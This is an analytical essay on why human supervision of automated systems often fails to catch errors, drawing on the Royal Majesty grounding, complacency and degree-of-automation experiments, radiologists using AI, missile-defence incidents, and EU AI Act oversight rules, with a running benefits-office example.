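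The receiver indicated the change with a series of chirps lasting one second and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark, because its engineers expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send no positions or to repeat the same one.

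As a check, the autopilot continuously calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This worked as long as the receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed readings, so they remained almost identical while the ship drifted miles away from both.

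The officers' manual check had the same flaw, because the coordinates they plotted on a paper chart every hour came from the GPS receiver. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the crew checked it after the grounding. Two officers said they had compared the systems during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had done so deliberately.

On the last evening the crew had several chances to discover the error.

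| Time on 10 June | The cue | The officer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target appeared where the first buoy of the Boston shipping lane should have been | The chief officer took it for that buoy, though glare kept him from seeing it; it was probably a buoy marking a wreck |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing; the red lights were on Nantucket |
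| By 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship swerved | The second officer took over the steering; the ship grounded five minutes later |

The second officer later said that he had checked the GPS, which showed the ship on track, and that the radar had perhaps missed the buoy. The captain had asked about the first buoy three times. On his visits to the bridge that night, he looked at the chart and the electronic map, and both showed the ship where it should be. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

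### What better feedback would have changed

Some cheap changes would probably have prevented the grounding. The NTSB concluded that an alarm that kept sounding until somebody switched it off would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. An autopilot that compared GPS with Loran-C could have detected the growing gap between the two positions as the ship approached land. Neither change would have reduced the amount of automation on the bridge, so this part of the case fits Norman's argument well.

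The officers had also learned from past failures to expect obvious signs of GPS trouble. When something briefly blocked the satellite signal, the electronic map jumped about and the autopilot usually sounded a loud alarm. On this voyage they heard no alarm. Feedback that reveals most failures can make people less likely to suspect a failure it doesn't reveal.

By the last evening, though, the second officer was getting the sort of feedback that Norman wanted from a human crew, because lookouts were telling him aloud about things that did not fit. He believed the map instead, which was detailed and showed the ship on its intended course. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display". They had plenty of information, but the most convincing part of it was wrong. A bigger or clearer map fed by the same receiver would have misled them more, because it would have shown the same wrong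 position more convincingly.

The ship's alarm for shallow water was effectively switched off. The officers normally set it to go off at three metres below the keel, but on this voyage it was set to zero, as it would be in harbour. At the usual setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The continuous GPS alarm might also have been less effective if it had sounded at every brief loss of signal, because officers who often silence an alarm for harmless reasons may start to silence it without looking.

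The grounding shows how a crew can explain away good cues, but it is weak evidence of how often crews do so, because investigators study the ships that run aground. Nobody writes a report when an officer sees an odd red light, checks the Loran-C and changes course.

The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system, and it proposed automating the supervision as the next stage. This resembles Norman's wish for more intelligent automation, but an automatic supervisor would help only if it used independent information. The autopilot's position check was already an automatic supervisor, and it failed because it lacked such information.

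### Control and automation as separate dimensions

An overseer who knows what a system is doing also needs a way to change it. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, each step towards more automation leaves the person with less control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman calls this scale "mind-limiting" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions, so a designer can try to increase both.

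| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Much human control** | Bicycle, piano | Camera, surgical robot |
| **Little human control** | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

A surgical robot is the best example of automation giving a user more control. The surgeon decides where to cut, and the robot allows more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs than a hand-held scalpel would. In the benefits office, software could calculate an award from all the registers, then let the clerk change any figure and see the new result at once. If she moved the bus driver's late wages back to March, she would see the refusal change to an award.

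Shneiderman does not recommend high levels of both automation and human control for everything. Nobody has time to approve an airbag's deployment, so its makers have to test it extremely carefully, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's designers gave the 737 MAX an automatic system that relied on a single sensor and that they believed could not fail. They left the system out of the user manual, and pilots received no training in how to override it. An example of too much human control is a car with no safeguards, which lets a drunk driver start the engine. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and also treats over-automation and over-control as different risks.

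One objection is that control is of little use to someone who isn't paying attention. The Royal Majesty was highly automated, and its officers could take over the steering at any time. The second officer saw no reason to do so until the ship swerved, and then he took over immediately. Similarly, the clerk at step four has a button that would stop the bus driver's letter, but she has not opened the file. Shneiderman himself observes that Tesla's "Autopilot" can make drivers less vigilant, partly because of its name and partly because its designers let drivers ignore warnings to watch the road.

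Even close attention may not keep people in control of an automated system. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which uses Shneiderman's two dimensions, gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which would make the traders' authority over them meaningless.

Shneiderman's supporters can reply that a button does not give people a high level of control if they have no reason to press it. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) of his later book, he wants automation to be comprehensible and predictable as well as controllable. He recommends displays that predict what a system will do next, and control centres that let a supervisor see what it is doing and why. On this reading, the officers of the Royal Majesty had poor control all along, because the bridge equipment hid the fact they most needed.

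This reply defends the idea by setting a stricter standard for control. If a high level of control requires an informed and attentive person, researchers have to test whether people stay informed and attentive under high automation, because a diagram cannot show that they do. Jamieson and Skraaning's control-room studies give Shneiderman some support, since they did not find the expected drawback of higher automation. Experiments with explanations and more transparent displays test whether designers can provide what he asks for.

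His other safeguards depend less on the operator. An interlock can prevent an irreversible mistake while the operator is looking elsewhere. Shneiderman notes that when trading programs cause a sudden crash, market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades. He also wants independent bodies to review systems before and after failures. The benefits office could delay any refusal that would put a tenant behind with the rent, and have an outside auditor examine a sample of files each month. Both measures would protect the bus driver even on a day when the clerk opened no files, but they rely on her less.

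Norman later also put more weight on attention. In an essay on automated cars, he recalled his old article as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent over hundreds or thousands of hours in which nothing goes wrong. Some American states allowed automated cars only if a trained driver sat at the controls, ready to take over. Norman thought this rule was unwise, although it sounded sensible.

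## The view that constant human watching is the wrong safeguard

Many laws, company policies and safety plans, like the rule for automated cars that Norman criticised, depend on one person to watch a mostly reliable system and step in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge wanted to keep that person in practice and Norman wanted to keep them better informed, but other researchers doubt that anyone can do the job well enough for an organisation to depend on it. They would rely mainly on safeguards such as random audits, automatic checks, and public bodies that can refuse to let an agency use a system.

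Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans because it conflicts with basic properties of the mind. But an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. A benefits clerk who catches half of the software's wrong refusals prevents a lot of harm, so the case against relying on her needs further arguments. Some argue that she is right to check less as the software becomes more reliable, and that the office should therefore expect her to. Others argue that naming her as the overseer reassures the public and shifts blame onto her without making the software safer.

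### How much checking is enough

The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove an operator was complacent. An operator with several instruments to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will be looking elsewhere during some failures. To prove complacency, an investigator must work out how often an ideal operator would have looked at the instrument and show that the real operator looked less often. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

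The ideal amount of checking depends on how often the system errs, how much harm an error does, how long a check takes and how likely the check is to find the error. Suppose the benefits clerk takes ten minutes to check a file and finds 80 per cent of the errors in the files she checks. For each error she misses, the office later spends ten hours handling complaints and corrections. If five files in a hundred are wrong, checking a hundred files takes her about 17 hours and saves 40. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the same 17 hours save eight. Checking therefore saves time overall when the error rate is above roughly two per cent. Below that rate, the office would lose less time if she checked no files.

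The calculation leaves out the claimant, who may lose his home. If the office counted each wrong refusal as a loss of 100 hours instead of ten, checking would be worthwhile at error rates as low as about 0.2 per cent. An accusation of complacency can therefore depend on how much the accuser thinks an error matters, and the clerk and the bus driver may reasonably disagree about that.

The calculation also assumes that the clerk knows the error rate. If she stops checking when the rate is one per cent, she will not notice if it rises to twelve, as it did in the office whose rent limit went out of date. She therefore has to keep checking some files to measure the rate, but a random sample is enough. If she checked 100 files a month, she would find one or two errors at first and nine or ten by the fourth year. The work would take about 17 hours a month, and she could do it on quiet mornings when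 she was alert.

The ideal amount of checking can stay the same as automation becomes more reliable. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation in which people do several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, and its best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty. Comparing operators with the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for can therefore show that they monitored poorly, as well as excuse them.

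### When errors become rare

Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions, the software gets a share *e* of them wrong, and the clerk catches a share *c* of those errors. Then 10,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors reach claimants. The figures in the table are invented, on the assumption that the clerk catches a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer, because she opens fewer files and expects fewer errors in them.

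| Error rate (*e*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 2% | 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |

When the error rate falls from five per cent to two, the software makes 300 fewer errors, but 20 more reach claimants. To prevent that increase, the clerk would have had to keep catching at least half of the errors. If the rate then falls to 0.5 per cent, fewer errors reach claimants than at the start. Harm can therefore rise before it falls, while an office that judges the software only by the software's error rate would see steady progress.

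In the last row, the clerk stops only 5 of the 50 errors that would otherwise get through. The office would do better to give her another job that prevented at least six errors, such as finding out which kinds of claim the software gets wrong. In the middle row she also misses most of the errors, but she still stops 80 of 200. A low catch rate is therefore not enough reason to remove her. The office also has to consider how many errors the software still makes and what would replace her.

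The table counts every error equally. But software may learn to handle ordinary claims first, so the remaining errors would be in unusual ones, such as a claim from a woman who is fleeing a violent partner and cannot give her address. If each of the last 45 errors did three times as much harm as an earlier one, together they would be as bad as 135 earlier ones, and the third row would be the worst. Errors can also come in clusters. An average rate of 0.5 per cent might mean eleven quiet months and one week in which a broken link to the tax register produces dozens of wrong awards. A clerk who misses isolated errors might well notice a cluster like that.

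### Experts who check every case

The clerk in the table relies on the software too much, but professionals can also rely on it too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. They saw only the image for some cases, and for others they also saw an AI system's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

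The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, although their estimates moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 70 per cent, and the AI also says 70 per cent. If the two used unrelated evidence, the combined estimate should be about 84 per cent. But if both responded to the same shadow, the AI's prediction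 adds no information and the estimate should stay at 70 per cent.

The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, matters more for anyone who wants a person to check every output. In the researchers' analysis, people who only give an AI too little weight still benefit from seeing its predictions, but people who double-count evidence can be less accurate than they would be without the AI. The best arrangement the researchers could find gave most cases either to a radiologist working without the AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer.

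The finding concerns how radiologists combined their judgement with an image classifier from 2019, so it is partly out of date and is little evidence of how accurate current systems are. It also depends on radiologists' present habits, which training might change. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more patients would be best served by a radiologist with AI help if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement.

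Different professionals may need different training. Alex Moehring, interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), described a similar experiment with fact-checkers. They sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true, and when the AI was very confident they did worse than it would have done alone. This came mostly from overconfidence in their own information. The radiologists judged their own information well but underrated the AI. Moehring also suggests training AI systems to check what the person is not already checking. In the benefits office, such software would compare the dates on the payslips, which the clerk no longer sees, instead of adding up the April total again.

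Together with the experiments on automation bias, these results make it hard to say that people generally trust machines too much or too little. They support a narrower criticism of human checking, which is that an organisation cannot assume a competent person and an accurate system will be more accurate together than either is alone.

### Who takes the blame

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that make this promise. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and Green argues that the evidence is against this.

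Green argues that an oversight policy that does not work can be worse than none because it gives a false sense of security. An agency might reject a program that wrongly refuses one claim in twenty, but buy it after hearing that a clerk will review each refusal. When harm follows, the agency and the supplier can blame the clerk. In Green's example from Detroit, police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph. The police chief blamed the arrest on poor investigative work. That may be true, but the department had also given the investigators a tool that made such poor work easy.

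The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the overseer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Similarly, an overseer who had little control over an automated system's failure may take the blame for it and protect the system's makers and owners. If a newspaper took up the bus driver's case at step four, the manager could truthfully reply that a named clerk was responsible for every letter, and might not mention that the clerk had time to check only 48 of the day's 80 files.

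Overseers can also shift blame to the computer. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. One of her examples is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to be consulted, but if it is usually right and the staff are overworked, its estimate may become the default, and a doctor can feel that the computer decided to end life support.

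The same decision can involve both a moral crumple zone and a moral buffer. The clerk may feel that the software refused the bus driver, while her manager believes the clerk did. Each can blame someone or something else, so neither has a reason to ask the supplier why the software merges two months' wages.

Responsibility can also make people check more carefully, which complicates the case against naming an overseer. Cummings reports an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results in computerised flight trials made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. But accountability can only help people who have the means to check. The clerk would need more than 13 hours a day to check all 80 files, five more than she has, even if she were told that she must answer for every letter.

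### Two missile-defence systems

An overseer's performance also depends on the organisation around them. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems with similar automation, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify aircraft and missiles on radar, pick out the threats and launch missiles at them without a human command, although a person can stop an engagement.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. For ballistic missiles, the reason was that operators have very little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings, operators had ten seconds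 to veto the computer's solution.

In some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year, however, the system was in its semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified target. Like the clerk at step three, whose approval the software needs, those operators had more formal authority than someone who can only veto. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that with badly trained staff, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system".

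Army researchers Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) point out in *The Human Side of Automation* that Patriot's successes against ballistic missiles came in a fully automatic mode that operators only monitored. They considered modern air defence too fast and complex for any other approach, and did not recommend going back to manual control. Their complaint was that the operator had become a supervisor, and that nobody understood well what the new job involved or how to prepare people for it.

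The Navy tended to rely on people. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft with Aegis, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might be faulty. But in 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian one.

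Kahn and colleagues emphasise the crew's extreme stress. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the controllers had to compare readings from different times and calculate the rate themselves during a battle. Her explanation fits Norman's view because it attributes the disaster to poor feedback. On either explanation, more human involvement did not help, since the crew overrode correct information with their own mistake.

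The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of accidents in different wars, and ships and land batteries face different threats. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it may reflect lessons from the Vincennes more than how that ship's crew was trained. The manual also required sailors to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not give the right identifying response, so even sailors taught to distrust the machine had a dangerous rule to follow.

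### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI, a category that includes software with which public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits. Article 14 obliges the companies that provide such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

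- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

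The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as assessing benefit claims, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 reflects much of the research. It mentions automation bias, and it requires that overseers have knowledge and the means to intervene as well as a formal right to do so. Its weak point is the duty to keep overseers aware of their own bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so an overseer could know about the bias and still follow a wrong recommendation. A provider can also supply everything the article lists without showing that real overseers catch errors, and Green's criticism of earlier policies would then apply.

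The requirement for two people may encourage what psychologists call social loafing, the tendency to take less responsibility for a task shared with a group. To limit this, Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. Article 14 may reduce the problem by requiring the two people to check "separately". If the second officer can see that the first has already approved a match, both may be less careful because each can rely on the other's check.

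Defenders of the Act can answer that it doesn't rely on overseers alone. Providers must also manage risks, test accuracy, make their systems keep logs, and monitor them after sale. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight under Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. But they share Green's worry, and write that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

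### What could take the watcher's place

Green proposes moving the main burden from individual overseers to institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

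Under this proposal, the manager who dropped the confirmation at step four in the benefits office would have had to show how many wrong refusals one clerk stops when 80 letters are waiting, perhaps by putting some files with known errors into the queue. The town could also have asked whether software should refuse help with rent at all, which a clerk cannot ask by putting a letter on hold.

But approval before adoption would not protect claimants from a rent limit that goes out of date three years later. The agency that wants the software would usually also produce the evidence for it, and few residents have the time or knowledge to find flaws in a technical study. Institutional oversight therefore needs somebody to keep checking after the vote.

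Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. In the first, people correct single outputs as they appear, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's report. In the second, developers and managers look for patterns across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. In the third, compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. The researchers judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a person is present. In the benefits office, the clerk could handle doubtful claims, an analyst could examine the random sample each month, and an outside auditor could have the power to suspend the software.

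These arrangements do not need anyone to stay alert all day, but they are slower. A monthly sample that included the bus driver's file might reveal the problem with late wages only after he had missed his rent, so it would help later claimants more than him. For decisions that nobody can reverse, such as launching a missile, the later checks come too late for the people involved, and somebody or something has to catch the error first.

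An automatic check is the obvious alternative to constant human watching because it avoids lapses in attention caused by boredom. But it tests only for problems its designers anticipated, and it may depend on the same data as the system it checks, as the position check on the Royal Majesty did.

Institutions can lose awareness as completely as a tired operator. The British Post Office had managers, investigators and lawyers, and its prosecutions went through the courts. Many sub-postmasters, who were closest to the work and in the best position to know, recognised that the accounts were wrong and said so. The Post Office believed the software instead and treated their objections as evidence of theft. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who called the scandal one of "the gross failure of management".

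The Post Office case is a serious problem for proposals to replace individual overseers with institutional ones, because it shows that an institution needs information from people who know the individual cases and can contradict the software without being punished. An auditor of the benefits office would have to find someone who can recognise that a late wage payment doubled a person's April income. If the office has been at step five for ten years, it may no longer employ anyone who has checked a payslip.

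## Does more automation leave people less able to catch failures?

Bainbridge and Endsley expected a clerk who supervises software to miss errors she would have caught while doing the work herself. Accidents such as the grounding of the Royal Majesty fit this expectation, but we can't know whether the same officers would have done better with less automation. Experimenters can make that kind of comparison by giving people the same task with more or less help from a machine, making something go wrong, and measuring how well they cope.

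### Three tasks at once

The best-known experiments on complacency varied how reliable the automation was while keeping the amount of it fixed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants steered by hand, managed the fuel and watched a set of gauges for malfunctions. An automatic routine detected most of the malfunctions, and participants were supposed to catch the rest.

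For some participants, the routine caught malfunctions at a constant rate of either about 88 per cent or about 56 per cent. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group caught about 33 per cent of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with 82 per cent in the alternating group.

In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They were very good at catching the malfunctions the routine missed, whether or not its reliability was constant. So the gauges were easy enough to read, and half an hour was not too long to watch them. Performance suffered only when participants also had to steer and manage fuel. The benefits clerk at step four has the same difficulty, because she answers the telephone while the letters wait. If somebody else took the calls, she might catch more wrong refusals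 without any change to the software.

Both groups in the main experiment had the same tasks, so a shortage of time cannot explain the difference between them. People seem to have watched less when the routine always behaved the same way. But the routine did the same work in every condition, so the experiment does not show that *more* automation makes people worse at catching failures. It also provides little evidence about systems that hardly ever fail, because even the better version of the routine missed about one malfunction in eight, which is too many for an airline to accept in an autopilot.

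### Taking in the data without working it out

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris varied the amount of automation students had in a navigation task. Some students decided unaided. For others, an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision, gave recommendations, acted once the student agreed, acted unless the student vetoed it, or decided everything alone. Then the system failed and the students had to continue by hand.

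Students who had worked with automation had lower situation awareness, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Awareness dropped most under full automation and less at the levels in between. Students with automation had still taken in the basic data, but they did worse on questions about what the data meant.

Because of that pattern, Endsley and Kiris blamed the shift from active to passive processing. Students who had simply stopped looking would have missed the data as well. A clerk watching the software at step four might likewise remember the bus driver's April income but never have asked why it was so high, a question she had to ask when she did the calculation herself.

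The experiment measured how long people took to decide, and how much a delay matters depends on the job. An extra half-minute on the clerk's first claim after a breakdown would hardly matter to the benefits office, but the crew at Bangalore discovered their mistake ten seconds before impact. The students had practised the task only briefly, so a nuclear operator or an airline captain might recover much faster, but they might also have much more to lose track of.

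### Eighteen experiments on one scale

The "lumberjack" hypothesis, that more automation improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle, goes further than either experiment. The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the meta-analysis, which three of them had co-written.

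The experiments used very different tasks and measures, so the researchers compared them using ranks. They ordered each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, starting with work done by hand. A condition ranked higher if the machine did more of one function, covered more functions, or took over a later function in the sequence from acquiring information to acting. They then ranked the conditions by their results, treating two as tied unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them.

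Finally, they used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau would be −1 if recovery from a breakdown got worse with every increase in automation, and +1 if it improved with every increase. If people recovered equally well after working by hand or with advice, but clearly worse after full automation, tau would be −0.82.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
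|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the clearest result, and the costs are less consistent. People with more automation did worse after a breakdown in five of the nine experiments that measured this. Awareness fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two, so the average fall was only just statistically significant. The fall in workload narrowly missed significance.

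Ranks also do not show how large an effect is. A delay of two seconds and a delay of two minutes count the same if both are statistically significant, and a small experiment that fails to detect a real effect contributes a zero. The averages therefore show which way results tend to go, but an engineer cannot use them to estimate how much a new function will impair recovery or how early the decline begins.

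The researchers looked for a turning point and thought they had found one where the machine stops helping people understand a situation and starts choosing what to do. Six of the experiments compared conditions on both sides of that point, and their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation, which resembles Endsley and Kiris's, is that choosing an action makes people engage with a situation, so people who no longer choose are less prepared when the machine stops.

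In the benefits office, the line is between step one, where the software fetches the facts, and step two, where it ranks the answers. A manager who read the meta-analysis might conclude that step one is safe.

The figure of −0.90 is a weak basis for that conclusion. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. A turning point is plausible and deserves a larger test, but so far it is only a promising pattern in two laboratory studies. In the bus driver's case, the software went wrong at the first step, before it recommended anything.

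### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

If the lumberjack effect is general, it should also appear among professionals doing their own jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it in a simulator that reproduced a nuclear power plant's control systems. Eight licensed crews of three followed their operating procedures using a computerised system that could carry out varying amounts of the work. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, beginning with a manual version.

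In a 2024 rejoinder to their critics, Skraaning and Jamieson describe the scenario the crews faced. The crews first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small valves that control larger ones. One of the small valves failed and left a relief valve stuck open, which the crew could solve by closing a separate block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, then made the relief system open again. This time the crew had to close the block valve quickly, or the temperature would fall rapidly and the reactor would lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused the same problem again.

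More automation did not change the crews' workload or make them slower or worse at dealing with the valve. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The degree of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores.

Wickens and colleagues published a critical reply the same year, and Endsley published another in 2024. The awareness result is the easiest to question. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight measurements, such as pressures and temperatures, had been, and they scored well if plant experts agreed with their ratings. But as Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley objected that operators may have worked out by the end of a scenario what they had not understood when the fault occurred.

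Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the stuck valve came up throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall one isolated event. They add that no awareness measure has yet been properly validated for this kind of work. They also reasonably object to a double standard, since the meta-analysis counted indirect signs of awareness, such as failing to respond when automation gave no alert. Still, knowing which measurements matter is only part of knowing what is going on. The scores are weak evidence that automation made the crews more aware, and no evidence that it made them less aware.

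The size of the experiment is a more serious problem for the performance results, because with eight crews, chance variation could easily hide a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect. They again found nothing close to significant for response time or task performance. The 94 per cent figure assumes an effect of a certain size, so the new analysis is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

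Endsley also argued that crews would have expected trouble after the first scenario, since a valve stuck open in all four. This objection is weakened by Skraaning and Jamieson's report that crews did not consistently learn and apply the solution. Some never found the block valve solution, while others used it in one scenario and took longer in another. But such variation also makes it harder to see what automation contributes to performance.

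Both sides use inconclusive results selectively. Endsley pointed to three earlier experiments that showed trends towards the lumberjack effect, none of them statistically significant. In one, 20 air traffic controllers tended to perform better without an aid for spotting aircraft on a collision course than with an unreliable one. Endsley is right that a non-significant result does not prove that automation had no effect, and such trends are a reason to run larger experiments. But anyone who counts trends this weak as evidence for the hypothesis must also count the nuclear crews' flat results against it.

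The operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, even though their measured performance did not decline. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed these ratings too readily. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the operators might have disliked an unfamiliar system for other reasons. The operators could also have been right about a drawback that did not affect performance in these scenarios. When the workload is light, a professional can compensate for having lost track of something by working harder, and performance would suffer only when a second or third problem arrived.

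### What each side counts as a failure

In the nuclear experiment, a valve broke while the computerised procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues argue that this was the wrong test, because the automation would have failed only if the procedure system had disappeared or given bad advice. They see no reason why a working system that helps people manage faults should make them worse at it, and think it might well make them better.

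Endsley agreed with most of the criticisms of Jamieson and Skraaning but shared their view that the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures. Automation depends on sensors, valves and other equipment, and operators have to deal with the result whichever part breaks.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, which prompted Endsley's reply, argues that researchers have defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only faults in the automation itself, while the broad one covers anything the automation does that surprises its user. Skraaning and Jamieson attribute the broad definition to earlier work by Wickens and a colleague, though it seems inconsistent with Wickens's objection to the valve. They worry that almost any bad outcome would count as a failure under the broad definition, and that an experimenter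 could no longer say what an experiment had tested.

They propose sorting failures by cause. An *elementary* failure is the loss of an automatic function, as when the benefits software crashes and the clerk's screen goes blank. In a *systemic* failure, interdependent parts work badly together. On the Royal Majesty, for example, the autopilot steered as designed but used positions from a receiver that had lost its satellite signal. A *human-automation interaction breakdown* comes from a poor fit between the automation and the people using it. The hidden mode change at Bangalore is an example.

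Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to widen the question further, to how a whole system of people and machines responds. That suits investigators who have to explain everything that went wrong in an accident, but an experimenter comparing two groups needs a narrower question.

These distinctions matter because more automation could help with one failure and hurt with another. If the benefits software crashes, the clerk knows at once that something is wrong, and she needs to be able to process claims by hand. If the software keeps running but treats two months' wages as one, she may still be able to process claims by hand, but she has no reason to start. The nine experiments on breakdowns in the meta-analysis all tested the first situation, in which people have to take a task back. Overseers of AI agents will often face the second,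 because an agent's confident reports can conceal an error.

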